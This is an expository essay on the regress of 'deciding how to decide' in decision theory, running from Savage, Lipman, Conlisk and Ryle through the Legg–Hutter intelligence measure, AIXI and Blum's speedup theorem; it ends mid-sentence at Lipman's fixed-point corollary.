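# Deciding how to decide: what general intelligence requires and where bounded agents stop

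## The problem of deciding how to decide

The problem of deciding how to decide, or the regress problem, is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. An object-level decision is a choice of an action in the world, such as which of two bets to take. A higher-order decision is a choice of how to make a decision at the level below, such as whether to use habit or a long calculation. If every decision requires a higher-order one, the result is an endless series of decisions, called the regress. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), observes that in daily life people stop at some finite point, and asks what would make it rational to stop there.

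Leonard Savage, the statistician who gave expected utility theory one of its standard forms, raised the difficulty in 1967. Under that theory, a rational agent multiplies the value (the "utility") of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the products and takes the option with the largest total. The agent must also act on everything that follows logically from what it knows. Savage imagined a person betting on a remote digit of pi. Because the digit follows from the definition of pi, the person would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage asked about "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking", and whether that would "entail paradox". Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) opens with this passage. In a 1954 book quoted in Conlisk's *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), Savage had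 considered treating calculation as one more act to choose, but suspected that this led to "fruitless and endless regression".

### A bet on a hard calculation

Lipman's paper also contains a simple bet that makes the levels easy to see. Here is a version of it. An agent can take a sure 100 dollars, or it can take a sum that is 0 dollars if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 dollars if it is not. The number is on a sheet of paper in front of the agent. The agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average amount of money it can expect, and it gives each outcome a probability of one half. (Perhaps whoever offers the bet tossed a coin to settle which kind of number to write down.) The uncertain option is then worth

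½ × 0 + ½ × 200 = 100 dollars,

the same as the sure one, and on its present beliefs the agent has no reason to prefer either.

An agent with unlimited powers of calculation would face no gamble here. The digits and the definition of a prime number determine the result, so one of the two outcomes to which a bounded agent gives a probability of one half is logically impossible. Lipman distinguishes knowing the payment rule in the sense of being able to read it from knowing what it yields. The bounded agent knows the rule only in the first sense. Similarly, most people who know the axioms of set theory do not know what theorems follow from them. Expected utility theory in its usual form assumes that an agent knows every consequence of what it knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

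Once the agent is uncertain in this way, it could try to work out whether the number is prime before choosing between the two sums of money. That raises its average payoff from 100 to 150 dollars before costs, so whether to do it depends on the method and on what the calculation costs. Trying every possible divisor is hopeless for a number this long, but a computer running a good modern test would settle the question quickly, with a tiny chance of error. An agent that does not know this, or does not know whether its calculator can run such a test, must also choose how to find a method. Lipman's suggestions include buying a book of algorithms and learning a new programming language. But some books are better than others, and so are some ways of picking one, so the agent would have to make those choices too.

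A decision procedure is a rule saying what to compute, in what order, and when to stop and act. Lipman describes it as a branching plan that starts with either an action or a computation. For each possible result of a computation, the plan specifies an action or a further computation. One procedure for the bet is to test whether the number is prime, then take the sure 100 dollars if it is and the other option if it is not. Taking the 100 dollars at once is also a procedure, one with no computations. Lipman also allows procedures that compute forever without acting, which is a real risk for an agent that always sees one more thing to check.

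In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) builds the same sequence of problems from a decision about how much to save for retirement. In the problem D₀, the options are amounts of money. D₁ adds ways of deliberating about the amount, and D₂ adds ways of choosing among those ways of deliberating. Each step seems to improve the description of the saver's situation for the same reason as the step before, so it is hard to justify stopping at D₁ or D₂. Conlisk reaches the same regress by considering the cost of thinking. Let P be a decision problem in which thinking is free, and let F be the operation of adding the cost of thinking to a problem. F(P) then includes the cost of solving P but omits the cost of solving F(P). The next problem, F²(P), includes that cost but omits the cost of solving F²(P).

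### Agents for whom thinking is costly

Deliberation cost is the time, energy or opportunities lost to thinking. Economists left it out of their models for most of the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the traditional "economic man" as having complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to solve an optimisation problem that is usually very complex. A bounded agent has limits on its time, memory or computation that are tight enough to affect its choices. Every human is a bounded agent, and so is any physical machine given a hard enough problem.

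Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), argued that a theory of rational choice should take an organism's limits as given. He wrote that part of what economists call the environment may lie inside the organism's skin, since how much an animal can compute restricts what it can do, as does how fast it can run. In chess, he estimated that there are about 10²⁴ legal sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each player, from a position in the middle of a game. When he searched two such positions only for lines leading to clearly won positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each. The experiment was rough, but the gap is so wide that more precise figures would hardly change the conclusion.

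The searcher in Simon's chess example looks for a move that is good enough. Economists call this satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a preset standard instead of searching for the best. Simon's other example is a person selling a house who would accept 15,000 dollars. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next, so it makes sense to have a figure in mind and take the first offer that reaches it. Thorstad's version is a traveller who wants a hotel room under 150 dollars, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and a continental breakfast. She checks rooms until one meets all four criteria, then books it.

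This saves a great deal of thought, but it can lead to a poor choice. Thorstad points out that the traveller will reject an excellent 100-dollar room because it is six miles away, and may end up in a barely acceptable one near the top of her budget. It is unclear whether her choice is rational, because her way of deciding seems sensible, yet she would probably give up the room she booked if someone showed her the other. The economist Frank Knight accepted this sort of result in 1921. When deliberation is not worth the effort, he wrote, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Thorstad thinks most philosophers will want to avoid this apparent paradox, and treats the clash between a sensible procedure and a poor action as a separate puzzle from the regress.

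Satisficing does not end the regress by itself either, because something has to set the standard, such as an acceptance price of 15,000 dollars rather than 16,000. Simon saw this problem and asked what a rational process for setting the price would be, but answering that question means making a higher-order decision.

### Three problems under one name

Writers on the regress often conflate three questions that need different kinds of answer: how an agent reaches a decision, what justifies that decision, and how to correctly describe the problem the agent faces.

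The question of procedure is what makes the decision at each level. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle raised it in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), arguing against the view that an action is intelligent only if an earlier inner act of planning guided it. Planning can also be shrewd or silly, so on that view shrewd planning would need earlier planning to guide it, and the series would have no beginning. An agent that had to decide how to decide before every decision would never get to the 500-digit number. The obvious way out is to say that something other than a decision can set off a decision. The agent may reach for its calculator because it was trained to, or because an engineer built it to.

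Mongin, in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000), accepts that every decision principle leads to a regress but thinks Ryle was wrong to infer absurdity from that alone. He points out that game theorists routinely assume that each player knows the rules, knows that the other players know them, and so on forever, and that they can restate this assumption without mentioning infinity. He adds that a person could pass through infinitely many stages in a finite time if the stages were short enough. The first point is a good reply to Ryle's logic, but the second is less help to a bounded agent, since any real brain or computer needs some minimum time for each step.

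An agent that reaches for its calculator out of habit has got past the procedural difficulty, but whether the habit is justified remains open. The economist Leif Johansen, whom Conlisk quotes, wrote in 1977 that "At some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds." This plausibly describes how people stop deliberating, but it gives no reason to trust the intuition. Mongin proposes a test he calls reflective coherence. A principle passes in a given case if it leads to the same conclusion when the agent applies it only to the outside circumstances and when the agent also applies it to its own use of the principle. Suppose testing the number would cost 300 dollars. If the agent maximises the payoff of the bet and treats thinking as free, it should test the number and then take the better option. If it also counts the 300 dollars, it should leave the number untested. Maximising leads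 to conflicting conclusions, so it fails Mongin's test in this case.

The problem of description mainly concerns whoever models the agent. An economist who wants to predict what the agent will do about the bet has to decide whether to list only the two payments as options, or also the calculator, the book of algorithms, and the ways of choosing a book. Thorstad sets three conditions on an answer. It should identify exactly which problem a bounded agent faces, show that in typical cases some rational action exists in that problem, and make it plausible that bounded agents face it. The last condition is hard to meet when the description includes many levels of deciding how to decide. According to Thorstad, the effort needed to solve each successive problem rises quickly while the benefit of the extra detail soon dwindles, so the richer descriptions look less and less like problems a bounded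 agent faces.

Lipman is concerned with description. In his view, the modeller, not the agent, has to think through the infinite sequence to find a model that includes all of the agent's options and all of its uncertainty about them. Lipman argues that such a model exists, but his proof does not explain how a real agent arrives at its choice, or what would justify that choice to someone who doubted it.

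### The charge of inconsistency

The regress is most damaging to a popular way of modelling limited rationality. The economist accepts that the agent cannot find the best action because finding it takes too much effort, but assumes that the agent weighs this effort against the benefit of a better choice and picks the best decision procedure. Lipman asks why an agent that chooses actions imperfectly, because doing better takes effort, would not choose procedures imperfectly as well. The same question arises if the economist instead assumes that the agent chooses perfectly among procedures for choosing procedures.

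William Baumol and Richard Quandt gave the approach a name in 1964, "optimal imperfection". The agent should go on refining its calculation until the cost of a little more refinement equals the expected gain from it. Conlisk writes this out. Let Π(X) be the payoff from a decision X, let T be the effort the agent puts into thinking, let C be the cost of one unit of effort, and let X(T) be the decision that the effort produces. In the original problem P the agent chooses X to make Π(X) large. In the augmented problem F(P) it chooses T to make

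E{Π[X(T)]} − C·T

large, where E stands for the expected value. If thinking is free, the agent thinks without limit and finds the perfect decision. If thinking is very expensive, it does none and falls back on a rule of thumb.

To use the formula, an agent has to know how its expected payoff improves with effort. That depends on Π, the function it found too complicated to maximise. In the bet, the agent would need to know how long a primality test takes and how likely its calculator is to complete one, and these may be no easier to find out than whether the number is prime. Conlisk therefore asks why an agent that cannot solve P should be able to solve F(P), which is often harder.

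Conlisk is nevertheless fairly tolerant of the models. An agent that faces similar problems many times might learn roughly how much thought they deserve, but only if the right amount stays the same from one problem to the next and the agent finds it. Otherwise, Conlisk regards optimal imperfection as an expedient compromise, though still a large improvement on ignoring the time and effort that thinking takes. He advises economists to work with P and F(P) and, at least at first, to neglect the rest of the regress. This is sound practical advice, but it does not answer the objection, and Conlisk does not claim that it does. He found only three papers that discussed the regress in any detail, including Lipman's.

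Some economists reply that real people never go beyond the first few levels. Mongin objects that if people stop optimising at some level, they may not really be optimising, and the theory no longer describes what its defenders wanted it to describe. If people do optimise at the higher levels without being aware of it, the economist has to specify the resources that thinking uses at those levels, which brings the regress back as a problem for the theorist.

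Another response is to give up optimisation and state the rule that people follow. Lipman objects that the choice of rule in such models is ad hoc. Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group, psychologists who study simple rules of thumb, used the regress to argue for their approach. They said that optimising under constraints leads to endless decisions about how much information to consider. Feeney (2001), in *Simple heuristics*, replied that in certain cases their own rules lead to an endless series of decisions about how best to decide. An agent facing the 500-digit number could follow the rule "take the sure thing" or "calculate whenever there is a calculator to hand". Both are easy to apply, but the agent still has to decide which to use.

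## What general intelligence could be required to do

A general intelligence is a system that can do well at many kinds of task, including kinds nobody prepared it for. The idea that such a system must deal with every layer of deciding how to decide could mean at least three things. The exhaustive claim is that it must reason about every layer before it acts. The capacity claim is that it must be able to reason about any given layer when doing so is worthwhile. The behavioural claim is that it must act as well as it would if someone had settled the layers well, whatever its internal process.

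An agent can satisfy one of these claims without satisfying the other. If a chess engine's programmers have worked out how long it should spend on each move, the engine may manage its time very well without being able to question the schedule. Within chess, it satisfies the behavioural claim but not the capacity claim. A person who can discuss methods of choosing methods has the capacity, but may still lose money on the 500-digit number.

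### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) used the name "intellectualist legend" for the view that planning must come before every intelligent action. On this view, a chef would have to recite a recipe to himself before cooking from it, and a hero would have to listen to a moral rule before swimming out to a drowning man. Intelligent planning would then need earlier planning, and so on without end.

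The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives three premises that together produce the regress:

1. Anyone who performs an action uses knowledge of how to perform it.
2. Knowing how to perform an action consists in knowing some fact.
3. To use knowledge of a fact, a person must contemplate that fact.

Suppose the agent with the 500-digit number decides to test it on a calculator. By the first premise, the agent uses its knowledge of how to test numbers. By the second, this is knowledge of a fact, perhaps that a certain sequence of keys runs a primality test. By the third, the agent has to contemplate that fact. But contemplating is also an action, so the agent needs to know how to do it, which requires knowing and contemplating another fact, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that the second premise is false and that knowing how to do something is different from knowing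 that something is true.

Ryle thought an agent would need more intelligence both to choose a rule and to apply it. The hero has to think of a rule about rescuing people from among thousands of others, including cooking recipes and the laws of logic. Rules are also general, while situations are particular, so a soldier can accept everything Clausewitz wrote about strategy and still be a bad general. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) had already described a chess player who memorises every maxim a better player can offer but still plays stupidly. He compared the intellectualist's position to an economy in which nobody can get a loan because nobody has any money.

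The exhaustive claim leads to the same trouble more directly, because it requires a higher-order decision before every decision. Suppose that each decision takes at least a millisecond and that the agent started running one second ago. It can have made at most 1,000 decisions in sequence. The first of them needed another decision before it, for which there was no time, so the agent cannot have made any decisions at all. The same reasoning works for any minimum decision time and any finite life. Ryle came close to this version of the argument when he wrote that people who had to plan their thoughts before thinking them "would never think at all".

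Mongin's suggestion that infinitely many stages could fit into a finite time does not help here, even if we ignore the limits of real machines. Suppose the decision at level 1 takes half a second, the one at level 2 a quarter of a second, and so on, for a total of one second. The agent still has to make the higher decisions first, and there is no highest level at which to start.

This argument leaves open one way to reason about every layer. An agent might reason about all the layers together, much as a mathematician can prove something about every whole number without checking each one. It would still have to begin that reasoning without first deciding to, so at least one thing it does would come from habit, training or design.

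### What the reply to Ryle leaves standing

In 2001, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the view Ryle had attacked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accepted Ryle's first premise only for intentional actions. A clumsy person who falls over does not use knowledge of how to fall, whereas a clown who tumbles on purpose does. They pointed out that contemplating a fact need not be intentional. A driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red, but does not have to bring that fact to mind on purpose. If contemplation can be unintentional, it needs no know-how of its own and the regress stops.

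They also drew on Carl Ginet, who had rejected the third premise in 1975. A person leaving a room may turn the doorknob and push automatically. The person knows that this opens the door and acts on that knowledge without putting it into words, silently or aloud.

In *Against intellectualism*, Noë (2005) objected that Ginet's example shows only that people have no conscious experience of formulating such facts. They might be contemplating them unconsciously, and an unconscious act is still something a person does. Stanley and Williamson had compared contemplation to digesting food, which people do without knowing how. Noë replied that the digestive system, not the person, digests food. His defence of Ryle's argument works only if people contemplate a fact whenever they use it, and he offers no evidence that they do. Even if they do, his defence would not save the exhaustive claim, because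 unconscious acts also take time.

Philosophers have tried to revive the regress argument without relying on contemplation. One version assumes that using a fact requires knowing how to use it. Stanley answered that if using a fact is an action that requires know-how, then using know-how should be one too, and Ryle's own theory would face the same regress. In 2017, Brian Weatherson proposed another version based on performances that are intelligent but not intentional, such as remembering to check a car's blind spot before reversing. Philosophers still disagree about whether know-how is a kind of factual knowledge.

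That dispute matters less for the regress of decisions than it might seem. The reply to Ryle works because knowledge can guide an act without the agent consulting it first, which some scholars think is all Ryle wanted to prove. This point is also enough to reject the exhaustive claim, whose defenders cannot use the reply because they insist that the agent must consult its knowledge first. Both sides of the dispute can therefore accept that an agent may act intelligently while relying on an unexamined layer, the outermost part of its way of deciding, which it uses but has not tested against alternatives.

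### A measure that looks only at behaviour

The best-known mathematical definition of general intelligence comes from *Universal Intelligence*, by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007). It starts from the informal idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action.

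One example is a guessing game with two coins. On each turn the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and it gets a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the chance of one head is one half and the chances of zero and two are a quarter each, so the agent should always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice this after a while and change its guess.

To get a single score, Legg and Hutter add up the agent's results over all the environments in a very large set:

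Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. The set E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million.

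The weights are controversial. Legg and Hutter justify them with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The definition is also hard to turn into a test. No program can compute K in general, and as Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, a computer can approach the value of Υ only in the limit.

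Legg and Hutter's formula represents an agent as a function that takes the history of the interaction so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. These probabilities could come from an algorithm, a person pressing buttons, or something no computer could imitate. This matters for the question of layers because two agents that respond in the same way to every history get the same score, even if one reasons carefully about its own reasoning and the other looks up each answer in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter accept this. They quote R. R. Gudwin, who wants to examine a system's internal architecture before calling it intelligent, and reply that it does not matter whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside.

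Their measure therefore fits the behavioural claim and requires no particular number of layers. But an agent may still need higher-order reasoning to score well in practice. Suppose an environment can send 10 different signals on each turn. After 100 turns there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could build a table with an entry for each. Any real agent has to produce its responses from something much more compact. Reasoning about how to approach an unfamiliar problem may be a good way to do that, which would make the capacity claim plausible as engineering advice.

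### AIXI and the cost of time

The agent with the highest possible universal intelligence is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined before he and Legg proposed the measure. On each turn, AIXI calculates how likely it is to be facing each environment in E, given that environment's simplicity and the history so far. It then considers every way the interaction could continue and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. Nobody can run AIXI on a computer, because it depends on K. Legg and Hutter add that, even with K available, calculating the expected rewards accurately would be practically impossible.

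AIXI has no higher-order decision to make because it loses no reward however long it calculates. The environment waits for its answer on every turn, which amounts to setting C, the cost of a unit of effort, to zero in Conlisk's formula for the best amount of effort. A shorter calculation could at best lead AIXI to an equally good action, so it would gain nothing by comparing different ways of calculating. Once AIXI had learned from experience how the 500-digit bet pays, it could take the better sum at once.

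An agent that takes time to compute has to consider whether the result is worth the delay. Suppose the sum the agent takes in the bet falls by one dollar for every minute before it chooses. If it chooses at once, it can expect 100 dollars. If it first runs a test that takes m minutes, it gets 100 − m dollars when the number is prime and 200 − m when it is not, an average of 150 − m. The test is therefore worth running if it takes less than 50 minutes.

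Now suppose the agent does not know how fast its calculator is. The test takes either 10 minutes or 90 minutes, with equal probability, and the agent cannot interrupt it. The average time is 50 minutes, so testing is worth 100 dollars on average, the same as choosing at once. But the agent can look up the calculator's speed in a manual in 4 minutes. If the calculator is fast, the agent runs the test and gets an average of 150 − 14 = 136 dollars. If it is slow, the agent skips the test and gets 100 − 4 = 96 dollars. Looking up the speed is therefore worth (136 + 96) / 2 = 116 dollars on average, 16 more than either of the other plans.

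Consulting the manual is a way of deciding how to decide, and here it is worthwhile. If finding the manual took 30 minutes, the same calculation would give (110 + 70) / 2 = 90 dollars, and the agent would do better to choose immediately. AIXI never faces this problem because no time passes in its environment while it computes.

An agent that looked up the speed out of habit would do as well in the 4-minute case as one that worked out the advantage, and it might do better, since working it out takes time. So a timed problem does not establish the capacity claim by itself. But if the manual is sometimes close by and sometimes far away, a fixed habit will lose money in some cases. The agent then needs some way to respond to the difference, which it could acquire by reasoning about the problem or by learning from many similar ones.

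Legg and Hutter considered whether to include resource limits in their definition of intelligence. They quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, in pursuing goals. Legg and Hutter call such additions either superfluous or wrong. If every possible machine has limits, the definition doesn't need to mention them. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent just because they used a lot of computation. They add that a rat with human abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

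This point about the word "intelligence" is reasonable, but it does not justify ignoring delay. A machine that answers too late has behaved differently from one that answers on time. One could keep their formula but record what the machine does at each tick of a clock, counting silence as an action. Slow thinking would then lower the machine's score in any environment that did not pause while it thought.

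### When there is no best program

The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some tasks have no fastest program, a result now called the speed-up theorem. An agent therefore cannot avoid higher-order decisions by finding the fastest program for every task once and for all.

Blum's speedup theorem implies that for any computable rate of improvement, however extreme, there is a computable function f, whose only values are 0 and 1, such that every program for f can be improved at that rate on all but finitely many inputs. If the rate is exponential, then for any program that computes f(n) in T(n) steps, another program needs at most log₂ T(n) steps once n is large enough. On a large enough input where the first program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, the second takes at most 1,000. The theorem also applies to the second program, so there is always a still faster one.

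Blum constructed f for this purpose. Roughly, he went through the inputs in order with a list of all possible programs, each with a time limit on each input. If any remaining programs finish within their limits on an input, f takes the opposite value to the answer of the first one on the list, and that program is crossed off. Any program that computes f correctly must therefore exceed its limit on almost every input. The programs near the top of the list have the longest limits, so simulating them takes the most work. A program for f can avoid much of this work by storing a finite table recording what happens to the first hundred programs. A program with a table for the first thousand is faster still on large inputs, and there is no largest table. The proof shows that suitable tables exist, but gives no general method for finding them.

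Such functions are artificial, and nobody is likely to need one in practice. The improvements also apply only to sufficiently large inputs, and the threshold can differ for each new program. For any finite set of inputs there is a fastest program, which may do little more than store the answers. The difficulty is also smaller for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding a factor of a large number. A method that Leonid Levin described in 1973 runs all possible programs side by side, giving more time to the shorter ones, until one produces an answer that passes the check. Apart from the time spent checking, this method is slower than any particular rival by at most a fixed factor, although the factor can be astronomically large.

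Under Blum's theorem, the behavioural claim still cannot require an agent to use the best program for every possible task, because some tasks have none. A workable standard has to specify the machine and the range of environments, as bounded optimality does. The theorem also complicates the capacity claim, because an agent that could keep looking for faster ways to compute f would always have more to find. It could not wait to run out of improvements before stopping.

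### Metacognition as a requirement

Psychologists call thinking about one's own thinking metacognition. It includes monitoring, such as noticing that an answer is probably wrong, and control, such as deciding to check the answer or to give up. The informal definitions of machine intelligence that Legg and Hutter collected mostly concern success in varied environments, and some mention limited time or computation. The closest definition to metacognition in their survey is psychologist Herbert Woodrow's description of human intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Google DeepMind has since included metacognition in its proposals for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI).

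Metacognition, in the ordinary sense, needs only one level above the original problem. An agent makes a higher-order decision when it estimates how likely its answer is to be right and uses the estimate to decide whether to keep working. Deciding whether such estimates are worth making adds another level. Neither ability implies that the agent can add levels indefinitely.

The capacity claim covers every level, but only one at a time and only when reasoning about that level is worthwhile. Someone who can add can handle any two whole numbers of manageable size without having added every pair. Similarly, a single skill of comparing methods might work both on methods for solving a problem and on methods for choosing those methods, just as a person who can compare two recipes can usually compare two cookbooks. The agent might be able to continue to higher levels until it ran out of memory or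 time.

A finite test could sample only a few levels. In a test based on the bet with the calculator manual, the tester could vary how long the manual takes to find, how fast the calculator is and how quickly the money shrinks, and see whether the agent consults the manual only when it should. An agent that did well on many unfamiliar versions would have handled two levels of higher-order decision. The tester could not tell from its winnings alone whether it had reasoned about those levels or learned a rule that happened to fit them.

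## A model that contains every level at once

An economist who assumes that a bounded agent picks the best decision procedure seems to have moved perfect rationality up one level. Lipman thinks this objection applies to a model that stops at an arbitrary level, so he looks for a model that includes every level. If a model lists every way the agent could think about its situation, including every way of thinking about how to think, there is no higher level left to add. The economist can then assume that the agent chooses whichever way looks best to it.

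### Computing as ruling out impossible states

Lipman attributes limited rationality entirely to how an agent perceives its options. The perception may be badly wrong, but the agent does what seems best given that perception. He traces this view to the philosopher Karl Popper, who pointed out that people explain even a lunatic's actions by supposing that the lunatic has bizarre beliefs about his surroundings. Lipman leaves out agents who see clearly which option is best and take another, because he thinks nobody could hope to predict behaviour based purely on whim.

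Decision theorists usually represent uncertainty with a set of states, each a complete and consistent description of how the world might be. This works badly for bets on mathematics. *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman, 1999) gives a variant of the 500-digit bet in which a person chooses between 100 dollars and a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is a given digit x, and holds 200 dollars otherwise. If the digit is not x, the box holds 200 dollars in every consistent state, so the model cannot represent a person's doubt about the digit.

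The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had met the same difficulty in the logic of knowledge. In the analysis he had used since 1962, an agent knows whatever is true in all the possible worlds it cannot rule out. Logical truths hold in every possible world, so every agent knows all of them and is logically omniscient. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* explains that an agent would know even tautologies (statements that are true because of their logical form alone) of any length, however little memory or time it had. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1975), Hintikka responded by admitting worlds that are logically impossible but that the agent still considers possible. In the 500-digit bet, the outcome that cannot happen is one of these worlds. The philosopher Ian Hacking had suggested something similar in 1967, in reply to Savage's question about the digits of pi.

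Lipman bases his account of thinking on this idea. A computation helps the agent recognise that some states it considered possible are inconsistent, and the agent then eliminates them. The computation gives the agent no new information from outside.

### Adding options and doubts in turn

The bet whose payment shrinks by a dollar a minute illustrates the first few steps of Lipman's construction. Let D₀ be the set of actions, here taking the sure sum or taking the uncertain one. Let S₀ be a set of states that represent the agent's doubt about those actions, here that the number is prime or that it is not. A function u₀ gives the payoff the agent thinks each action would have in each state.

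A computation is a function that assigns each state a "word" from a fixed set L, called the language, which has at least two members. L might contain strings of 0s and 1s, or the sentences of a logical system. A primality test, for example, produces one word if the number is prime and another if it is not. D₁ is the set of all procedures the agent can assemble from the actions and computations about S₀. It includes everything in D₀, because acting immediately is also a procedure.

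These procedures bring doubts of their own, such as whether the test takes 10 minutes or 90. The modeller puts them in a new set, S₁. A full state now has two components, one for whether the number is prime and one for how long the test takes. New computations become available, such as looking up the calculator's speed in the manual, and they lead to a larger set of procedures, D₂. The agent may not know how long it will take to find the manual, so the modeller needs S₂, and the construction continues:

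D₀ → S₀ → D₁ → S₁ → D₂ → S₂ → …

Lipman assumes very little about the agent's perceptions, since they are its gut feelings before it has thought about anything. He mainly requires that adding options to the list leave the agent's view of the old ones unchanged. If taking the sure sum at once seemed worth 100 dollars in D₀, it still seems worth 100 dollars in D₂.

Lipman is looking for a fixed point, a description that stays the same when the modeller repeats the step that produced it. Let U(O) be the agent's doubts about a set of options O, and let D(U(O)) be the set of all procedures the agent could use to reduce those doubts. A fixed point is a set of options for which

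O = D(U(O)).

Such a set already contains every way of resolving the agent's doubts about its members. It is easy to find one for a perfectly rational agent, which has no such doubts, or for an agent that cannot compute at all. It is hard to find one for an agent that has doubts and can do something about them.

### Why some computations have to go

If every function from states to words counts as a computation, there is no fixed point. Suppose there are three states and two words, "yes" and "no". For any group of states, some computation produces "yes" in exactly those states, so there are 2³ = 8 computations. With n states there are 2ⁿ. Cantor proved that any set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members. The agent can turn each computation into a procedure by running it and then acting, so there are always more procedures than states.

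Lipman asks how the states could then capture all of the agent's doubts about the procedures. A single state can describe many procedures, so the count alone does not answer his question. But in his construction, each round of new procedures adds a component to the state, and an unrestricted computation can depend on all the components so far, however many there are. Each new level therefore allows a computation that was not available at any earlier level.

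He therefore limits how much a single computation can reveal by letting it depend on at most ξ components of the state, where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is a fixed number. This restriction is mild because ξ can be a very large infinite number.

### A procedure that belongs to no finite level

Even with this limit, the levels D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on usually leave out some procedures. Let D_ω be the set of all procedures that appear at any of these levels. The modeller has recorded every doubt about the procedures in D_ω, because each one appears at some finite level and the doubts about it appear there too.

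A procedure could run a computation about S₀, then one that depends on S₁, then one that depends on S₂, and so on without end. A procedure in D₁ can use only S₀, a procedure in D₂ can use only S₀ and S₁, and the same pattern holds at higher levels. The endless procedure uses Sₙ for every finite n, so it is not in any Dₙ and therefore not in D_ω. But the agent could perform every computation in it, so the procedure should be on the list.

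The example also works when the agent acts. Suppose the agent stops and takes a payment as soon as a computation produces "yes", and moves to the next level whenever it produces "no". If each result is equally likely, the agent will run two computations on average. The procedure is still missing from D_ω, because it has to specify what to do after any run of "no" answers, and those instructions refer to every level.

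To find out when this happens, Lipman counts the histories of a procedure. A history is a record of the computations the agent has run and their results, including the empty record it has before it starts. With two possible outputs and at most two computations, there is one empty history, at most two histories after one computation and at most four after two. That makes at most

1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories.

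Such a procedure contains at most three different computations, one at the start and one for each result of that first computation. If each depends on a finite number of components, the components they use have a highest level, and the procedure appears in the sequence soon after that level.

The same reasoning works whenever each computation has finitely many possible results, each procedure has a maximum number of steps, and ξ is finite. The countable sequence D₀, D₁, D₂, … is then enough, and D_ω is a fixed point. A limit on steps is not enough by itself. If L contains every English sentence, one computation might have infinitely many possible results, and the agent could follow the first result with a computation from level 1, the second with one from level 2, and so on. This procedure takes at most two steps but uses every finite level.

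Lipman also considers the assumption that the agent's doubts end after finitely many levels, but he rejects it as far too strong, since the doubts represent the limits of the agent's rationality. He accepts a limit on steps for an agent that has a deadline and needs some minimum time for each computation. Without a deadline, he thinks there should typically be time for one more computation. For a physical machine, however, the limit is hard to avoid, because the machine will eventually break down or run out of energy, and it can produce only finitely many distinct outputs before then. If each of its computations also depends on finitely many components, the ordinary sequence is long enough.

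### Continuing the sequence past infinity

Lipman wants a result that does not need these assumptions, so he continues the sequence with the ordinal numbers, which continue past all the counting numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the finite numbers. ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on come next, and ω + ω comes after all of those. Ordinals such as ω and ω + ω, which have no ordinal immediately before them, are called limit ordinals. At a limit ordinal, the modeller collects everything from the earlier levels, while at other ordinals they add new procedures and new doubts as before. The endless procedure, for example, first appears in D_{ω+1}.

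Going further does not always help. A procedure that runs one computation from level ω + 1, one from level ω + 2, and so on is missing at ω + ω for the same reason that the earlier procedure was missing at ω. Whether going further helps depends on how many steps it takes to approach the limit ordinal from below. The cofinality of a limit ordinal α, written cf(α), is the length of the shortest increasing sequence of smaller ordinals that passes every ordinal below α. Both ω and ω + ω have cofinality ω.

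Let S^α be the set of full states whose components come from all levels below α. Let H_d be the set of histories of a procedure d, and let # be the possibly infinite number of members of a set. Lipman proves two theorems.

*Theorem 1.* If α is a limit ordinal, then D_α = D(S^α) if and only if, for every procedure d in D(S^α),

cf(α) > max{ξ, #H_d}.

*Theorem 2.* For every ordinal α and every procedure d in D_α,

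#H_d ≤ 1 + #L + (#L)² + (#L)³ + …

Theorem 1 says that a fixed point exists if the shortest route up to α is longer than both the number of components a computation can use and the number of histories any procedure can have. Under that condition, no procedure can draw on levels all the way up to α. Theorem 2 extends the count of 1 + 2 + 4 to procedures of unlimited length. Its upper bound depends only on the size of the language, so the number of histories a procedure can have does not keep growing as the modeller moves to higher levels.

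Mathematicians already knew that for any size, however large, there is a limit ordinal with a greater cofinality. Lipman can therefore choose one whose cofinality exceeds both ξ and the bound in Theorem 2, which gives the corollary he wanted:

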